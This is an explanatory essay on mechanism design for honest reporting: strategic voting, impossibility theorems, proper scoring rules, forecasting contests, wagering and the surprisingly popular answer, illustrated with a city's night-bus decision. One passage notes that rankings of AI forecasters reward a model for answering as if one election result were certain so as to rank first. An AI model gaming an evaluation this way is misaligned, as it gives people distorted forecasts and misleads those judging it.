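Say the city asks what share of its late-night transport budget should go to buses, with the rest going to taxi vouchers. Ana wants 90%, and Ben and Chloe want 40% each. Honest answers average 57%. If all three answer strategically, Ana says 100%, Ben and Chloe might say 10% each, and the average is 40%, exactly what Ben and Chloe want. But they need some idea of what the others will say, because if both said 0%, the average would be 33%, lower than either wants. Exaggerating one's weight carries no such risk, so it is easier than exaggerating one's answer.

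Renault and Trannoy show that strategic voting in a large population can move the result by up to 21 percentage points when the average person wants 50%. As a real example, they cite a French training tax that firms must pay but can direct to the schools and programmes they choose. Small firms typically give everything to one institution. But people may exaggerate less than the theory predicts. In an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, misreporting was not strong, and the results fell between the honest and the strategic outcome.

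An AI system could expect exaggeration and discount extreme answers. Kawamura (2008) analyses this situation in *Communication for Public Goods*, where a decision-maker wants to choose the level of a public service that is best for everyone on average. Each person privately knows their own ideal level, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose one of ten people wants 0.8. If the decision-maker believes everyone, an honest answer from that person leads to an expected level of only 0.53, because the other nine want 0.5 on average. The person therefore has a reason to ask for more than 0.8. Kawamura proves that with two or more people there is no equilibrium in which everyone reveals exactly what they want. Extreme answers come from people with moderate preferences as well as those with extreme ones, so the decision-maker learns less from those answers.

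If people can say only "more" or "less", they cannot exaggerate how much more or less they want, and Kawamura finds that these answers stay informative however large the group is. A city might therefore get more reliable information by asking "Should there be more than three buses a night?" than by using a ten-point scale.

Even this depends on the decision-maker wanting roughly what the people it consults want. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) models a moderate conflict between the two sides' interests. Adding even a tiny probability of situations in which they disagree can prevent communication completely, whereas earlier theory predicted that the decision-maker would learn everything. The decision-maker can't fully learn the truth no matter how many people it asks.

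### What voting rules can't do

A better voting rule might seem able to make honesty the best policy. Two famous theorems, one by Allan Gibbard and one by Mark Satterthwaite from the 1970s, show how limited the choice is. Suppose voters rank the options in any order they like, and the rule picks one winner without using chance. As the encyclopedia article *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* sets out, at least one of three things must then be true:

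1. One voter is a dictator, who can always choose the winner.
2. Only two options can ever win.
3. Some voter can sometimes gain by voting insincerely.

The yes-or-no decision about the bus falls under the second case. A simple majority vote on it is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. But no strategyproof rule for a yes-or-no decision can respond to confidence or strength of preference. Suppose that, given everyone else's answers, Ben's "no" would stop the bus if he said he was 95% sure but not if he said 60%. He would then say 95% whenever he opposed the bus, even if he was less sure. To remove that incentive, the rule has to treat all his "no" answers alike.

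Using ratings instead of rankings doesn't help when there are three or more options, because a broader theorem by Gibbard covers rules under which voters grade the options. In the earlier choice between four bus routes, route B beat the ten students' favourite, C, by 110 points to 100. If three students lower their rating of B from 5 to 0, its total falls to 95 and C wins. *Preference Intensity Representation* shows that in large elections, two rules that add up voters' scores are strategically equivalent if they allow the same extreme ballots. A scale from 0 to 10 then works like a ballot on which people tick the options they accept. The result doesn't hold for small electorates, where, according to *Overstating*, voters no longer need to overstate their preferences.

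Using chance makes more rules possible. Suppose two residents must choose between a hospital, a campus and a station route, and each rates their favourite at 10 and their least favourite at 0. If their favourites differ, the rule chooses the third route as a compromise when both rate it 5 or higher, and otherwise tosses a coin between the two favourites. This seems to reward honest ratings. Someone who rates the compromise at 7 would rather have it than an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 5 on average.

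But suppose Ana likes the station route best, rates the hospital route at 9 and hates the campus route. Ben likes the campus route best and rates the station at 6 and the hospital at 0. If Ana is honest, a coin toss decides between station and campus. If she pretends to like the hospital route best and the station route second, the rule picks the station route as a fair compromise, and she gets her real favourite for certain.

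In 1980 Aanund Hylland proved that no rule of this kind can work, in a paper that remained unpublished. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof. The theorem has these conditions:

- There are at least three options, and a finite number of them.
- Each voter has a single favourite but can otherwise rate the options in any way, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.
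- Voters compare lotteries by their expected utility.
- If everyone has the same favourite, the rule chooses it for certain.
- The rule is strategyproof, so no voter can ever raise their own expected utility by misreporting.

Only random dictatorships meet these conditions. Each voter has a fixed chance of being picked, and that person's favourite option wins. The chances can differ between voters, but they can't depend on what anyone reports. A city could decide beforehand to give bus drivers twice the chance of other residents, but it couldn't give anyone a better chance for feeling more strongly.

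Random dictatorship also ignores compromises. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. That second choice would probably suit everyone, but it has no chance of winning.

A strategyproof rule can differ slightly from a random dictatorship if people can't express, or don't notice, very small differences between options. Dutta and colleagues give an example with two voters and three options in which such a rule sometimes chooses a shared second choice. Their formula implies that if ratings move in steps of one eighth, this compromise has at most a one-in-nine chance of being chosen. As the steps get smaller, any such rule approaches a random dictatorship, so the exception is too small to be of much use to a city.

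The theorems imply that a city which wants to use strength of preference has to give up one of the conditions. It could restrict the kinds of preferences it deals with, which is how medians avoid the problem, or it could make reports costly. On questions of fact, it could pay people for accuracy. The theorems don't imply that people will always lie or that every lie does much harm.

### People who want the same outcome

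So far, each person has wanted the result to be close to their own answer. When people want it to be correct, exaggerating their confidence can work against them. In the earlier forecast of passenger numbers, Ana's estimate was four times as precise as Ben's, and weighting the estimates accordingly gave a combined forecast of 280 with a standard deviation of about 45. If Ben claims to be as precise as Ana, their estimates get equal weights, and the standard deviation rises to 56. If Ben will be riding the bus and wants it to be the right size, this makes him worse off.

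*Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) models people who choose how confident to be in themselves. Each person starts with an unbiased estimate of the same number, and their errors are uncorrelated. Each person then repeatedly updates their estimate by mixing it with their neighbours' estimates. A person's self-confidence, z, is the weight they give their own estimate in this mix, and each person chooses z to make their own final estimate as precise as possible.

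If nobody is completely stubborn (z = 1), the group eventually agrees on a weighted average of the first estimates. At a strict equilibrium, where anyone who changed their z would do worse, each person's weight in that average is proportional to their precision. This is the best possible combination, even though each person considers only their own final estimate. If Ana and Ben are equally central in the network, Ana gives up a quarter as large a share of her opinion each time as Ben does of his, and they eventually agree on 280.

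Some equilibria are worse. If two people are equally precise and no one else is more precise, both can ignore everyone else, and neither gains by being the only one to give way. However, Como and colleagues prove that the group reaches a strict equilibrium if randomly chosen people keep revising their self-confidence to whatever level is best for them. This result depends on everyone wanting accuracy, since a resident who wanted a low forecast would have good reason to be stubborn.

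Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) show in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that a shared goal also makes honest voting rational if each person's weight matches their ability. If the weights are equal, less able members can sometimes help by not giving their real opinion. Suppose two members of a three-person committee are each right two thirds of the time and the third is always right. If all three vote honestly, the majority is right eight times out of nine. If one of the weaker members always votes "yes" and the other always votes "no", their votes cancel out and the expert decides, so the committee is always right.

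Abstaining is a simpler way to let experts decide. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, explain why people might abstain even when voting takes no time or effort. In a version of their example, all residents want a night bus if it will be cheap to run and oppose it if it will be expensive. At least one resident knows which is true, and the others think there is a 90% chance that it will be expensive. If the other uninformed residents abstain, an uninformed resident should abstain too, despite being 90% sure that "no" is the right vote. The informed residents all vote correctly, so her vote can affect the result only if there is exactly one informed resident and she votes the other way, creating a tie by voting for the wrong option.

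Partisans, who want one side to win whatever the facts, never abstain in this model. If one side has more of them, some uninformed independents vote for the other side to offset the imbalance. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that large elections then almost always produce the result that fully informed voters would have chosen. This requires voters to know roughly how many partisans each side has, which people filling in a city survey probably don't know.

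Feddersen and Pesendorfer use the model to explain why voters already at the polls leave parts of the ballot blank. In the 1994 Illinois elections, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment, even though it came first on the ballot. *Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the idea to voters with many levels of expertise and finds that many still ignore their own information and abstain. An AI system that pressed residents to answer every question could therefore make its forecast worse. Blank answers could also come from people who are busy or don't care, so the system would do better to offer "I'd rather leave this to people who know more" as an answer.

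### Shared and private interests in experiments

Experiments support the idea that confidence is more trustworthy when people have common interests. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which pairs of students tried to match a computer-made likeness of a suspect to one of nine photographs. One student had a good likeness and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's. They earned money by agreeing on the right face. Students with better evidence tended to be more confident and to persuade their partners. The researchers stress that this applies only when interests coincide. A customer has little reason to believe a used-car dealer who confidently says a car will last another five years.

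In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman, 2025), the better-informed player in each of 55 pairs could profit by misleading the other about which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. These players tried to deceive their partners in a substantial minority of trials. That is much less often than the theory predicts for people who care only about money, but it is enough to make confidence less reliable, because the partner can't tell when it is happening.

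Private interests can also lead confident people to stop taking part. Kuroda, Takahashi and Kameda (2023), in *Majority rule can help solve difficult tasks*, showed 63 students in Japan rapid sequences of tilted patterns and asked whether the average tilt was clockwise or counterclockwise. After each answer, a student could either join a majority vote in a group of up to 25 and earn 500 yen if the majority was right, or rely on their own answer and earn between 500 and about 1,400 yen if that answer was right.

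More overconfident students were more likely to leave the vote. The researchers estimated overconfidence from the students' earlier bets. More skilful students also seemed more likely to leave, but this effect was uncertain. The researchers also used the students' answers to simulate groups of 25. On the easier tasks, voluntary votes were less accurate than the answers of people who had left. On the harder tasks, more people stayed, and the vote could be more accurate than the answers of those who left.

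Kuroda and colleagues warn that weighting the remaining voters by confidence might make a group's decision worse. The groups were simulated, and the students made one-off choices without learning how they had done, so the size of the effect could be different in a city. But the same incentive is plausible there. A bus company that is sure the night route will make money may prefer to keep quiet and bid for it, and no weighting of the residents' answers can recover what the company knows.

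Similar incentives can arise when developers train an AI model on people's feedback. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that annotators may answer strategically if they expect to benefit.

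## Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

People exaggerate their confidence when there is no penalty for being wrong. On questions of fact, the city can change this by paying people according to how accurate their forecasts turn out to be, but some natural payment formulas encourage exaggeration. Suppose the city pays €1 for every percentage point that a person gave to the outcome that occurred. Ben, who is 60% sure that the night bus will lose money, expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = €52 if he says 60%, but €60 if he says 100%.

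A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to misstate confidence. It sets a forecaster's payment based on the forecast and the outcome, so that the expected payment is highest when the forecast is honest.

### The quadratic and logarithmic scores

The quadratic score, which Brier proposed in 1950, is probably the best-known example. If a person gives an event the probability y, then

score = 1 − (y − x)²,

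where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Complete certainty scores 1 if it turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong.

To see why honesty pays, suppose the person really believes that the probability is p. They expect to score 1 − (1 − y)² with probability p and 1 − y² with probability 1 − p, so their expected score is

p(1 − (1 − y)²) + (1 − p)(1 − y²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)².

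The person can change only y, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero if y = p and lowers the score otherwise, so the person scores highest by reporting honestly.

Ben's expected score is 0.76 if he says 60% and 0.67 if he says 90%. Exaggerating therefore lowers his expected score by 0.3² = 0.09, or €9 if the city pays €100 times the score. The further his report is from his belief, the lower his expected score. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, call a rule with this property "effective", which is a stronger requirement than being proper.

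The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to whatever happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily. The table shows how much someone who believes 60% loses on average by claiming more.

| Report | Loss, quadratic score | Loss, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.31 |
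| 99% | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| 100% | 0.16 | infinite |

The city can't collect an infinite penalty from a resident who is "100% sure" and turns out to be wrong. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that a score without a lower limit can't guarantee non-negative payments. The quadratic score has a lower limit, so it is more practical for payments to the public.

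### People who dislike risk or waiting

The proof assumes that people care only about their average payment. Someone who dislikes risk can make the payment safer by moving their forecast towards 50%, where the quadratic score is 0.75 whatever happens. For example, if a resident is 90% sure and her satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, she does best by saying about 83%.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a known correction, which sets payments so that the person's satisfaction is proportional to the score. For this resident, the city would pay in proportion to the square of the score. That works only if the city knows how she feels about risk. A simpler solution is to set each person's chance of winning a fixed prize by their score, so that a score of 0.76 gives a 76% chance. Cautious and reckless people both prefer a higher chance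 of winning, so the city doesn't need to know how they feel about risk.

Impatience can distort people's forecasts of when an event will happen if they are paid only after it happens. Suppose Ana thinks the bus is equally likely to break even after one year or after three, and values a euro in three years at 80% of a euro in one year. Her best report for "one year" is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, rather than the 50% she believes. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, found strong evidence that people in a forecasting tournament adjusted their predictions in this way. They infer that existing forecasts of this kind probably overstate the chance that events will happen early. The city can avoid the problem by asking what will have happened by a fixed date and paying everyone then.

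### Forecasters who care about the decision

Ben also dislikes the bus, and a good score may matter less to him than stopping it. If Ana and Chloe answer honestly and the city combines the three answers by Bayes' rule, Ben can turn the forecast to "no" by claiming about 86% confidence. Assume for now that the city will learn whether the bus would have covered its costs even if it never runs. Exaggerating from 60% to 86% costs Ben 0.26² = 0.068 in expected score. In general, lying pays if

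value of the influence gained > payment scale × (report − belief)².

At a scale of €100, the lie costs Ben €6.76, so he will tell it if stopping the bus is worth €50 to him. To deter him, the city would need a scale of about €740, and it would then pay him about €560 on average for an honest report. The city might accept that expense for three advisers, but hardly for thousands of residents.

In a large consultation, one person seldom decides the result, which weakens the temptation to exaggerate but doesn't remove it. Suppose each extra percentage point that Ben claims raises the chance of cancellation by 0.4 points. An exaggeration of d (where 0.1 means ten points) then gains him 0.4 × €50 × d = €20d and costs him €100d². His best choice is d = 0.1, so he says 70%. With a scale ten times as large, he would exaggerate by only one point. A small enough exaggeration always gains him more than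 it costs, because the gain is proportional to d and the cost to d².

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, found a way to remove the incentive altogether when the decision-maker knows what the expert has at stake. In his example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster about the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would like the mayor to expect rain. Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision:

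payment = proper score − the decision's value to the expert.

The expert receives that value anyway, so the deduction cancels it out and leaves only the score to maximise. In Ben's case, the city would pay him €100 times his score and deduct €50 if it dropped the bus. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty best for such an expert has this form, though the city can choose which proper score to use.

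The deduction may discourage Ben from taking part. At a scale of €40, he expects an honest forecast to leave him with €30.40, including the value of the decision. If he thinks the city will drop the bus without hearing from him, he would rather stay silent and get the €50. A scale of at least €67 solves this, because even someone who is only 50% sure then expects at least €50. A fixed fee for taking part would also work.

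Knowing the stake is harder. If the city puts Ben's stake at €50 and the truth is €55, he can still gain €5 by changing the decision. At a scale of €100, he can profit from exaggerating by up to 22 points. Boutilier shows that such errors do limited harm, because small misreports matter only when the forecast is close to the point where the decision changes, and the decision-maker is nearly indifferent there. He suggests a score that penalizes misreporting most heavily around that point.

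The city can't just ask Ben what his stake is either, because he could lie. If he claimed to love the bus, the city would deduct money when it ran the bus instead of when it dropped it, giving him a second reason to want it dropped. It seems better to follow Boutilier's other advice and consult people whose interests are small or match the city's. A transport planner from another town would be cheaper to keep honest than a local taxi owner.

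Boutilier's mayor will find out whether it rained whatever she decides, but if Ben's exaggeration stops the night bus, nobody learns the outcome and the city can't score him. One remedy is to decide partly by chance. The city could promise at least a 10% chance of a trial, however bad the forecast looks, and divide each person's score by the probability that the trial would go ahead. Someone whose forecast cut that probability from 90% to 10% would be one-ninth as likely to get a score, but the score would count nine times as much. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) uses this correction, called importance weighting, in a method for groups whose members have both forecasts and preferences. The drawback is that the city must sometimes run a bus it expects to fail.

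### Getting at the evidence behind a number

Even an honest probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014) begin *Elicitation for Aggregation* with the example of Alice, who wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow. Bob says 80% and Carol says 10%. Alice can't combine these forecasts sensibly until she learns that Bob spent the day studying radar images and Carol glanced out of the window.

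A proper score for tomorrow's rain can't show how much evidence a forecaster has. Two people who both believe the chance of rain is 80% expect the same payment from any given report, even if one knows much more than the other. Frongillo and colleagues prove that a payment based on one observation can draw out only what a person's probabilities for that observation already reveal. One observation is therefore enough to reveal how much evidence people have if and only if those with different amounts of evidence always have different probabilities.

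One observation is often enough when the question asks for a number. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of birdwatchers who report how many birds they expect to see per minute, and the same reasoning applies to passengers on a bus. Suppose passengers turn up at random at some steady but unknown rate. Someone who knew the rate exactly and expected m passengers a night would give their forecast a variance of m. Someone who had watched for only n nights would also be unsure of the rate, which adds m/n. If a person reports an expected number m and a variance v, the city can therefore work out

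n = m / (v − m).

Two residents might both expect 20 passengers a night. If one reports a variance of 30 and the other 21, the first has the equivalent of two nights' evidence and the second has 20 nights' worth. The city can count the passengers on a single night and use a proper scoring rule to pay each resident for their reported average and variance. Real passengers often travel in groups, which would make the conversion from variance to nights of evidence inaccurate, but the payments would still reward residents for reporting both figures honestly.

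Yes-or-no questions need two observations. Alice asks each person for the probability p of rain on one day, and for the probability b that two comparable days will turn out the same, both wet or both dry. Someone who knew the exact chance of rain would expect a match with probability

q = p² + (1 − p)².

Someone with less evidence should expect a match more often, because if the first day is wet, that suggests that rain is likelier than they thought. Under the standard model for this kind of learning, the number of observations behind a person's belief is

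n = (1 − b) / (b − q).

Alice rewards p with a logarithmic score and b with a quadratic score, so honesty is the best strategy on both. Suppose Bob gives p = 80% for rain and b = 70% for a match. His q is 0.68, so n = 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15. Carol gives 10% and 85%. Her q is 0.82, so n = 0.15 ÷ 0.03 = 5. If their prior beliefs carry almost no weight, Alice can treat Bob as having seen 12 wet days out of 15, and Carol as having seen half a wet day out of 5. The combined forecast is then 12.5 out of 20, or 62.5%, whereas a plain average of their forecasts would be 45%.

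The method requires very precise answers. The two residents both say 70% for the night bus, one after checking ten similar routes and the other after checking 100. Their honest answers to the matching question would be 61.8% and 58.4%. If the first resident rounds to 60%, the formula gives 20 routes instead of ten. If the second rounds to 58%, it gives infinitely many. The method also doesn't show whether two people looked at the same routes. For a public survey, asking how many routes someone checked is cruder but probably more reliable, at least if people have no reason to lie. The matching question suits specialists who are used to working with probabilities.

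### Forecasts given as a range

People with little evidence may prefer to give a range, such as "between 50% and 70%". Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no ordinary scoring rule can reward people for stating such ranges honestly. They call a rule proper if the honest range does at least as well as any other report under every probability in that range. The only rules that meet this condition give every forecast the same score.

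The reason is easy to see for a yes-or-no question where people can report "50–70%" or "0–100%". At any probability from 50% to 70%, a person whose true range is 50–70% must not expect to earn more from the wider report, and a person whose true range is 0–100% must not expect to earn more from the narrower one. So both reports must have the same expected payment at every probability in that interval. A report's expected payment is a straight line when plotted against probability, and two straight lines that agree over an interval are the same line. The two reports must therefore pay the same amount as each other if the event happens, and also if it doesn't. The same argument applies to any other range, since it also overlaps with 0–100%, and a similar argument covers single numbers.

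Singh and colleagues cite a similar conclusion from 2012, when Seidenfeld and colleagues showed that scores for ranges must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let a more precise forecast beat some imprecise ones. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler added in 2015 that this can reward false precision, which a city asking about uncertainty wants to avoid.

Singh and colleagues trace the problem to indecision. A person who believes only that the probability lies between 50% and 70% has no single expected payment for a report, and may be unable to tell which of two reports is better. The decision-maker can help by announcing how they will turn a range into a decision. If the city says it will use the midpoint, the person can work out their best report. But reporting "60%" is then as good as reporting "50–70%", so the person has no reason to mention the range.

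The solution is to announce a lottery over such rules and draw one only after the person has reported. Suppose the city will pick a random point along the reported range and pay a quadratic score for the probability at that point. A draw one quarter of the way up turns "50–70%" into 55%. Only the person's true range gives the right probability for every draw. If someone whose true range is 50–70% reports "55–65%", the midpoint is still right, but every other point is wrong, by up to five percentage points at the ends.

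This works only if the person judges each draw by the matching point in their own range, as if they believed 55% when the draw landed a quarter of the way up. Someone who always feared the worst would reason differently. The incentive is also weak, since reporting "55–65%" lowers the expected score by at most 0.0025. Singh and colleagues propose giving the forecaster a share of what the decision-maker gains from acting on the forecast, but the choice of whether to run a bus is too coarse for that, because 55% and 65% may well lead to the same decision.

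### Prizes for the best forecaster

So far the city has paid each person according to their own score. Witkowski and colleagues note that this is rare outside laboratories. Most forecasting contests rank people by score and reward only those at the top. This is cheaper to organise and attracts more attention, but it also brings back the incentive to overclaim.

In one example, two forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever scores better. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 91% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating lowers her expected score by 0.012 but quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

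Contestants do behave like this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that rankings of AI forecasters create the same incentive. If many questions depend on who wins an election, a model that answers them all as if one party were certain to win may have a better chance of ranking first than one that honestly allows for both results.

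People in the lead have the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert who knows which way each of many biased coins tends to fall, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. Suppose each coin falls the way she expects 90% of the time. If she honestly says 90%, she beats her rivals when more than 70% of the coins fall as expected. If she says 70%, she needs only more than 60%. So she understates her confidence to protect her lead, and she still has reason to do so when there are more coins, contrary to what many organisers assume. However, Monroe and colleagues find that two contestants stay roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will say.

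Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone fix the winner. Their alternative is a lottery in which, with n contestants,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

A contestant can't change the others' scores, so she can improve her chances only by raising her own expected score, which is highest when she reports her true belief. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.9% chance if she says 91%.

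The prize is then awarded almost at random, which does little to reward skill. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a lottery for each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as their number grows. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says that an ordinary contest among n honest forecasters needs a number of events proportional to log n, while the lottery needs n log n. With 1,000 contestants, that is roughly 1,000 times as many. A compromise in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) needs far fewer events than the lottery but makes people only approximately honest. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no important contest that has used either method.

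Their own proposal scores people, without using chance, against the best combination of other contestants' forecasts, which it finds by checking which forecasts have matched outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance occurs, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible score in an ordinary contest. Under this proposal, she might be compared with an estimate of 4% and do well. On real forecasting data, the method predicted who would do well on new questions better than ordinary scoring did. It is less clear whether the method keeps people honest, because Srinivasan and colleagues could not analyse its incentives directly. It might also penalise a resident who knows something nobody else does.

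A city that can check only a few dozen forecasts a year can't reliably identify its best forecaster with any of these contests. If it wants forecasters to report their true confidence, it should pay each one according to their own score and not name a best forecaster.

### Staking money on forecasts

Paying everyone for their score can be expensive. In a wagering mechanism, the participants pay each other. Each person gives a forecast and puts up a stake. After the outcome, each person receives

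net payment = own stake × (own score − average score weighted by stakes).

Suppose Ana stakes €20 on her 90% chance that the bus will cover its costs, and Ben and Chloe stake €10 each on 40%. With the quadratic score, the payments are:

| | Bus covers its costs | Bus loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +€3.50 | −€6.50 |
| Ben | −€1.75 | +€3.25 |
| Chloe | −€1.75 | +€3.25 |

Each column adds up to zero, so the city neither pays nor earns anything. This is called budget balance, and *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that paying people separate scores lacks it. Nobody can lose more than their stake. People who care only about average earnings still do best by being honest, because each person's payment rises with their own score and they can't affect anyone else's score.

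All three expect to profit (Ana by €2.50 and the others by €1.25 each), which is possible only because they disagree. If Ana realised that the others might know something she didn't, she might prefer not to bet. The size of a stake is therefore a poor measure of how much someone knows, and it also depends on how rich they are and how much they like gambling.

Wagers this small do little to stop people who care about the decision from exaggerating. If Ben claims to be 90% sure that the bus will lose money, the exaggeration costs him 68 cents on average, which he would gladly pay to stop the bus. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) adapts the method to groups of language models. Developers may find it easier to ensure that these forecasters have no outside interests.

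Forecasters can stake influence instead of money. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) describes systems that update forecasters' weights after each outcome. Forecasters who want more influence may then misreport to increase their weight. To prevent this, the system can treat each forecaster's current weight as their stake and use a wagering mechanism to redistribute the total. Someone who forecasts well gains weight that others lose, and each person maximizes their expected weight in the next round by reporting honestly.

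### How the score suggests a pooling rule

Scoring rules also bear on how to combine the forecasts once people have given them. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that each proper score has a natural pooling rule to go with it. To find it, ask how much more a forecaster earns if the event happens than if it doesn't. For someone who says y, the difference is

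- 2y − 1 under the quadratic score,
- log(y/(1 − y)) under the logarithmic score.

The matching pool is the forecast whose difference is the weighted average of everyone's differences. It is the linear pool under the quadratic score and the logarithmic pool under the logarithmic score.

Neyman and Roughgarden justify the match with a story about a middleman. The city asks him for a forecast and will pay him according to a quadratic score. He knows nothing about buses, so he consults Ana, Ben and Chloe and promises each a third of the score their own forecast earns. If he passes on the linear pool's 57%, he makes a profit of 0.056, or €5.56 at €100 times the score, whether or not the bus covers its costs. Any other forecast would earn him less in one of the two cases, so the linear pool gives him the highest guaranteed profit.

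A guaranteed profit is a cautious aim, and a city usually wants the most accurate forecast. If the three residents have independent evidence and started from even odds, the right probability is 80%. A middleman who reported 80% would gain 0.20 if the bus covered its costs and lose 0.26 if it didn't. At that probability, he would make 0.11 on average, twice the guaranteed amount. The matching pool is a sensible choice when the city doesn't know how people's evidence overlaps.

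Using the pool that matches the scoring rule also makes it easier to learn weights from experience. The combined forecast's score is then a concave function of the weights, so a search for better weights can't get stuck at a false peak. Neyman and Roughgarden show that, for scores with upper and lower limits, a simple method that adjusts the weights slightly after each outcome will approach the performance of the best fixed weights. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, so 100 times as many forecasts make it ten times smaller. This guarantee takes the forecasts as given, so the system still needs a way to keep people honest when their forecasts affect their weights.

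### Why preferences are different

All these methods need an outcome to score against, and Chloe's wish for the night bus has none. If the city instead paid her for giving the same answer again in six months, she could earn a perfect score by claiming certainty and then repeating her answer.

Paying her for an accurate forecast of how often she will ride the bus has a similar flaw, because she might take a few extra trips to make her forecast correct. The count also wouldn't show how much she valued each trip.

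Chloe has less control over what other people say. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) has people predict the average value that others will report in a survey and pays them according to a proper scoring rule. The Bayesian truth serum also asks for predictions of other people's answers. These predictions can be checked against the answers people give, but a good score shows that Chloe understands her neighbours, and she could understand them very well while exaggerating how much she wants a bus.

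## Using people's predictions of other people's answers

If the city rejects the night bus, it can't score residents' forecasts of how the bus would do, because there will be no outcome to compare them with. But it can still ask residents to predict each other's survey answers, and compare those predictions with the actual answers. On questions of fact, this comparison can sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong.

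### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew only that it is a large and famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Koriat studied questions like this, which most people get wrong. Weighting people by confidence didn't help, because those who said yes and those who said no were about equally sure. Most people also said yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and they were right.

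A better confidence formula wouldn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues show this with an idealised version of the two questions, in which everyone applies Bayes' rule perfectly. People know the first three rows of this table, but not which answer is right.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share who say yes if "yes" is right | 20/21 | 2/3 |
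| Share who say yes if "no" is right | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Right answer | **No** | **Yes** |
| Share who actually say yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of those who say no | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Someone who leans towards "yes" on Philadelphia works out their confidence as

(7/12 × 20/21) ÷ (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

The same calculation for Columbia also gives 2/3. A system that is given only votes and confidence therefore gets identical data for both questions. It has to give the same answer to both, so it gets one wrong.

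Prelec and colleagues prove that this can happen with any set of votes and confidences. Whichever answer one picks, there is a starting probability that would make it the right one. To find it, divide each group's share of the vote by that group's confidence in the chosen answer, add up the results and take 1 over the total. For "yes" this gives

1 ÷ (2/3 ÷ 2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 1/6) = 1/3,

which is Columbia's starting point. For "no" it gives 5/12, which is Philadelphia's.

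So the system lacks the starting odds, which the Bayesian calculation for the night bus also had to divide out. With them, it could answer both questions. Every group of two people who say yes and one who says no would multiply the odds of "yes" by 0.29 on Philadelphia and by 6.4 on Columbia. But people can seldom say what they would have thought before they knew anything in particular about Philadelphia, so it is easier to ask them what other people will say.

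### The surprisingly popular answer

The method that Prelec and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Ask each person for an answer, yes or no.
2. Ask each person what percentage of people will say yes.
3. Average the predictions.
4. Choose "yes" if more people said yes than the average prediction, and "no" if fewer did.

In the idealised Philadelphia question, people who say yes think there is a two-thirds chance that they are right, so they predict that 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 86%, will say yes. People who say no predict 71%. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% say yes, so the rule gives "no". For Columbia, people who say yes predict 50% and people who say no predict 25%, which average 42%. The actual share is again 67%, which is higher than predicted, so the rule gives "yes".

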